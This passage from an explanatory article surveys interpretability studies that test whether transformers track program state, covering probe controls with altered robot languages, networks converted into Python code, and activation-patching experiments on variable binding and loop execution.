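4. Train a new probe to predict these states from the old activations.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

Jin and Rinard used two altered languages. "Flip" swaps left and right. "Adversarial" changes every command, so that `move` turns the robot left and `turnRight` moves it forward. A robot that starts facing east, with no obstacles nearby, would go through these states:

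| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 east, facing east | 1 east, facing east | at the start, facing north |
| `turnRight` | 1 east, facing south | 1 east, facing north | 1 north, facing north |
| `move` | 1 east and 1 south, facing south | 1 east and 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing west |

If the activations contain only a list of commands, a probe should be able to learn any of these languages about equally well. If they already contain the robot's real state, the original language should be easier. The results favoured the original:

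| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

In the control, the largest probe scored 76.1% for a language the model had never learned, so the original score of 82.3% doesn't by itself measure how well the model tracks the robot. The 6.2-point difference isn't an exact measure either, because a probe may work out the altered state from the original one. This is especially easy for flip, where the robot's path mirrors the original unless an obstacle interferes.

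The adversarial comparison is also biased in the other direction. In the original language, two of the five commands only affect markers, which the probe doesn't have to predict, and two turn the robot. In the adversarial language, four of the five turn the robot. A probe working from a list of commands would have more turns to track, so it might do worse even if the model had learned nothing about the robot.

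The grids in the prompt may also help the original probe, since they show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Jin and Rinard tested this by replacing the result grids with empty ones and feeding the model ready-made programs, which is the closest their study comes to execution. For the state after the latest command the model had processed, the advantage was then only 0.1 to 0.7 points over flip, depending on the probe, but 4.8 to 15.1 points over the adversarial language. The model's training included no empty result grids, so this test may underestimate what it had learned.

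Jin and Rinard (2024) acknowledge in *Latent Causal Probing* that their first control did not meet the conditions for a valid comparison. Those conditions require the altered language to be at least as easy to probe as the original, whether the model was trained on the language being probed or on the other one. They therefore rotated the meanings of `move`, `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, so the altered language still has one move and two turns. They also removed the result grids from the probing data.

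Scores were still higher for the original language than for the altered one. For states after 6 to 10 commands, the two larger probes scored about 48% and 51%, an advantage of 12 and 15 points. For states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands, they scored higher, at about 52% and 58%, but the advantage was only 4 and 7 points. The training data included no results from programs of these lengths, so the model could not simply have recalled them.

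This is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the robot's real state. It falls far short of showing a full simulation, although MIT News wrote that the model "spontaneously developed its own conception of the underlying simulation". The probes covered only three features of the robot, made many errors and could not show whether the model used the information to write its programs.

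### Networks that can be read as code

Lee and colleagues converted transformers into Python, so researchers can read the code instead of using probes. They could do this because each component of these transformers carries out only simple operations, such as looking up or counting values. The tasks include counting and sorting but not program execution.

Networks with the same test accuracy can differ in whether they carry out the intended algorithm. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the counting task before and after adding examples with larger counts, and both sets of networks got 100% on random tests. But unlike the retrained networks, one of the earlier ones failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. Each of those 42 inputs contained a value that occurred six or seven times. Only 222 possible inputs contain such a value, so a random test will include few of them.

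Even a correct intermediate value doesn't guarantee a correct method. In another task, the network has to list values from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer is 4, 3, 1, but one network gave 4, 4, 1. Its code correctly counted four 4s. For the second place in the answer, the other parts of the code slightly favoured 3:

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
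| Effect of the count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The correct count led the network to choose 4 again. Even if a probe had read this count perfectly from the activations, that would not have shown that the network ranked values correctly. After a new training run on changed data, a larger share of whole answers was right, but a network from that run also counted correctly and misused the count, giving 4, 1, 1 for the same input.

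Readable code doesn't necessarily reveal the whole algorithm. Each of these two ranking programs has over 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the general method. Converting a network to code can also change what it does, because a component can mix several operations during training but has to use one in the code. At one point in training, an addition network got 90.5% of answers right, while the code extracted from it got 14.2%.

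### Changing activations and observing the output

Li and colleagues note that probes show which information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares one such method to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same place, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first and lets the first continue. If the first run then produces the second run's output, the variable controls the output.

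Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used this method on a transformer that does predict program results. Its programs consist of 16 assignments and a question about one variable. Here is a shorter example:

```
k = 2
j = k
d = 7
w = j
#w:
```

The last line queries w, which is 2. To get the answer, the network has to follow the chain from w to j to k. The training programs had chains of one to four assignments, and the network got over 99.9% of new programs right.

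Wu and colleagues traced how it did this by changing the number at the end of the chain, for example from `k = 2` to `k = 5`, and running the network on both versions. They copied the activations at one layer and one place in the text from the changed run into the original run. If the network now answered 5, those activations carried the value that determined the answer. For most programs, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next as it passed through the layers.

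The researchers also identified small parts of the activations that seemed to represent numbers or variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the output as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the part for names did so in 87%. This is direct evidence that the network used these representations to follow assignments.

Linear probes alone would have given a very different impression. Wu and colleagues trained them to read the values of all variables after each line, and the best one got the complete state right only 8.9% of the time. The network did not store the whole state in one place in a form that a linear probe could read, so a low probe score doesn't show that a network can't execute programs.

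Swapping activations also revealed a shortcut. Partway through training, the network got 56% of answers right, largely by giving the number on the first or second line. The trained network still used part of this method. When the answer was on line 1, it often sent that number straight to the end of the text instead of following the chain. On programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, its accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on line 1 but stayed high when it was further down. This difference between the two procedures had not shown up in a test on programs like those used in training.

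The more general procedure also worked on chains of up to 13 assignments. The network has only 12 layers, so it must have combined some of the steps in the longest chains instead of following one assignment per layer. Wu and colleagues did not examine how. Their programs contain no arithmetic, loops or branches.

For large language models, the causal evidence is less complete. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied two-step questions, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that opposite into Spanish. The intermediate result was clearly readable from the activations in some cases but not in others. Copying activations between related questions had different effects in the two groups, which suggests that a model can reach some answers through the intermediate result and others more directly.

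Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied how the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predicts the single-digit outputs of short Python programs. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the correct answer from the model's activations. They also copied the activations into a prompt without the program and tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer. On average, the probe succeeded 10.7 layers before the copied activations did, so a probe can read an answer many layers before the model can use it.

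Chen and colleagues then compared loops with unrolled versions, which write out every pass as separate statements. A probe could read the answers at about the same layer in both, but answers in the unrolled versions more often failed to reach a form that the model could use. For 70 unrolled programs that the model had got wrong, the researchers replaced the outputs of components in two late layers with those from the matching loops. This corrected 13 answers, while outputs from randomly chosen programs corrected none.

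These late activations therefore affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the model executed the loop. Both versions have the same correct output, so the copied activations may have contained that output. A more informative experiment would change a variable's value after one pass through the loop and check whether the model's answer changes to match what the remaining passes would produce.
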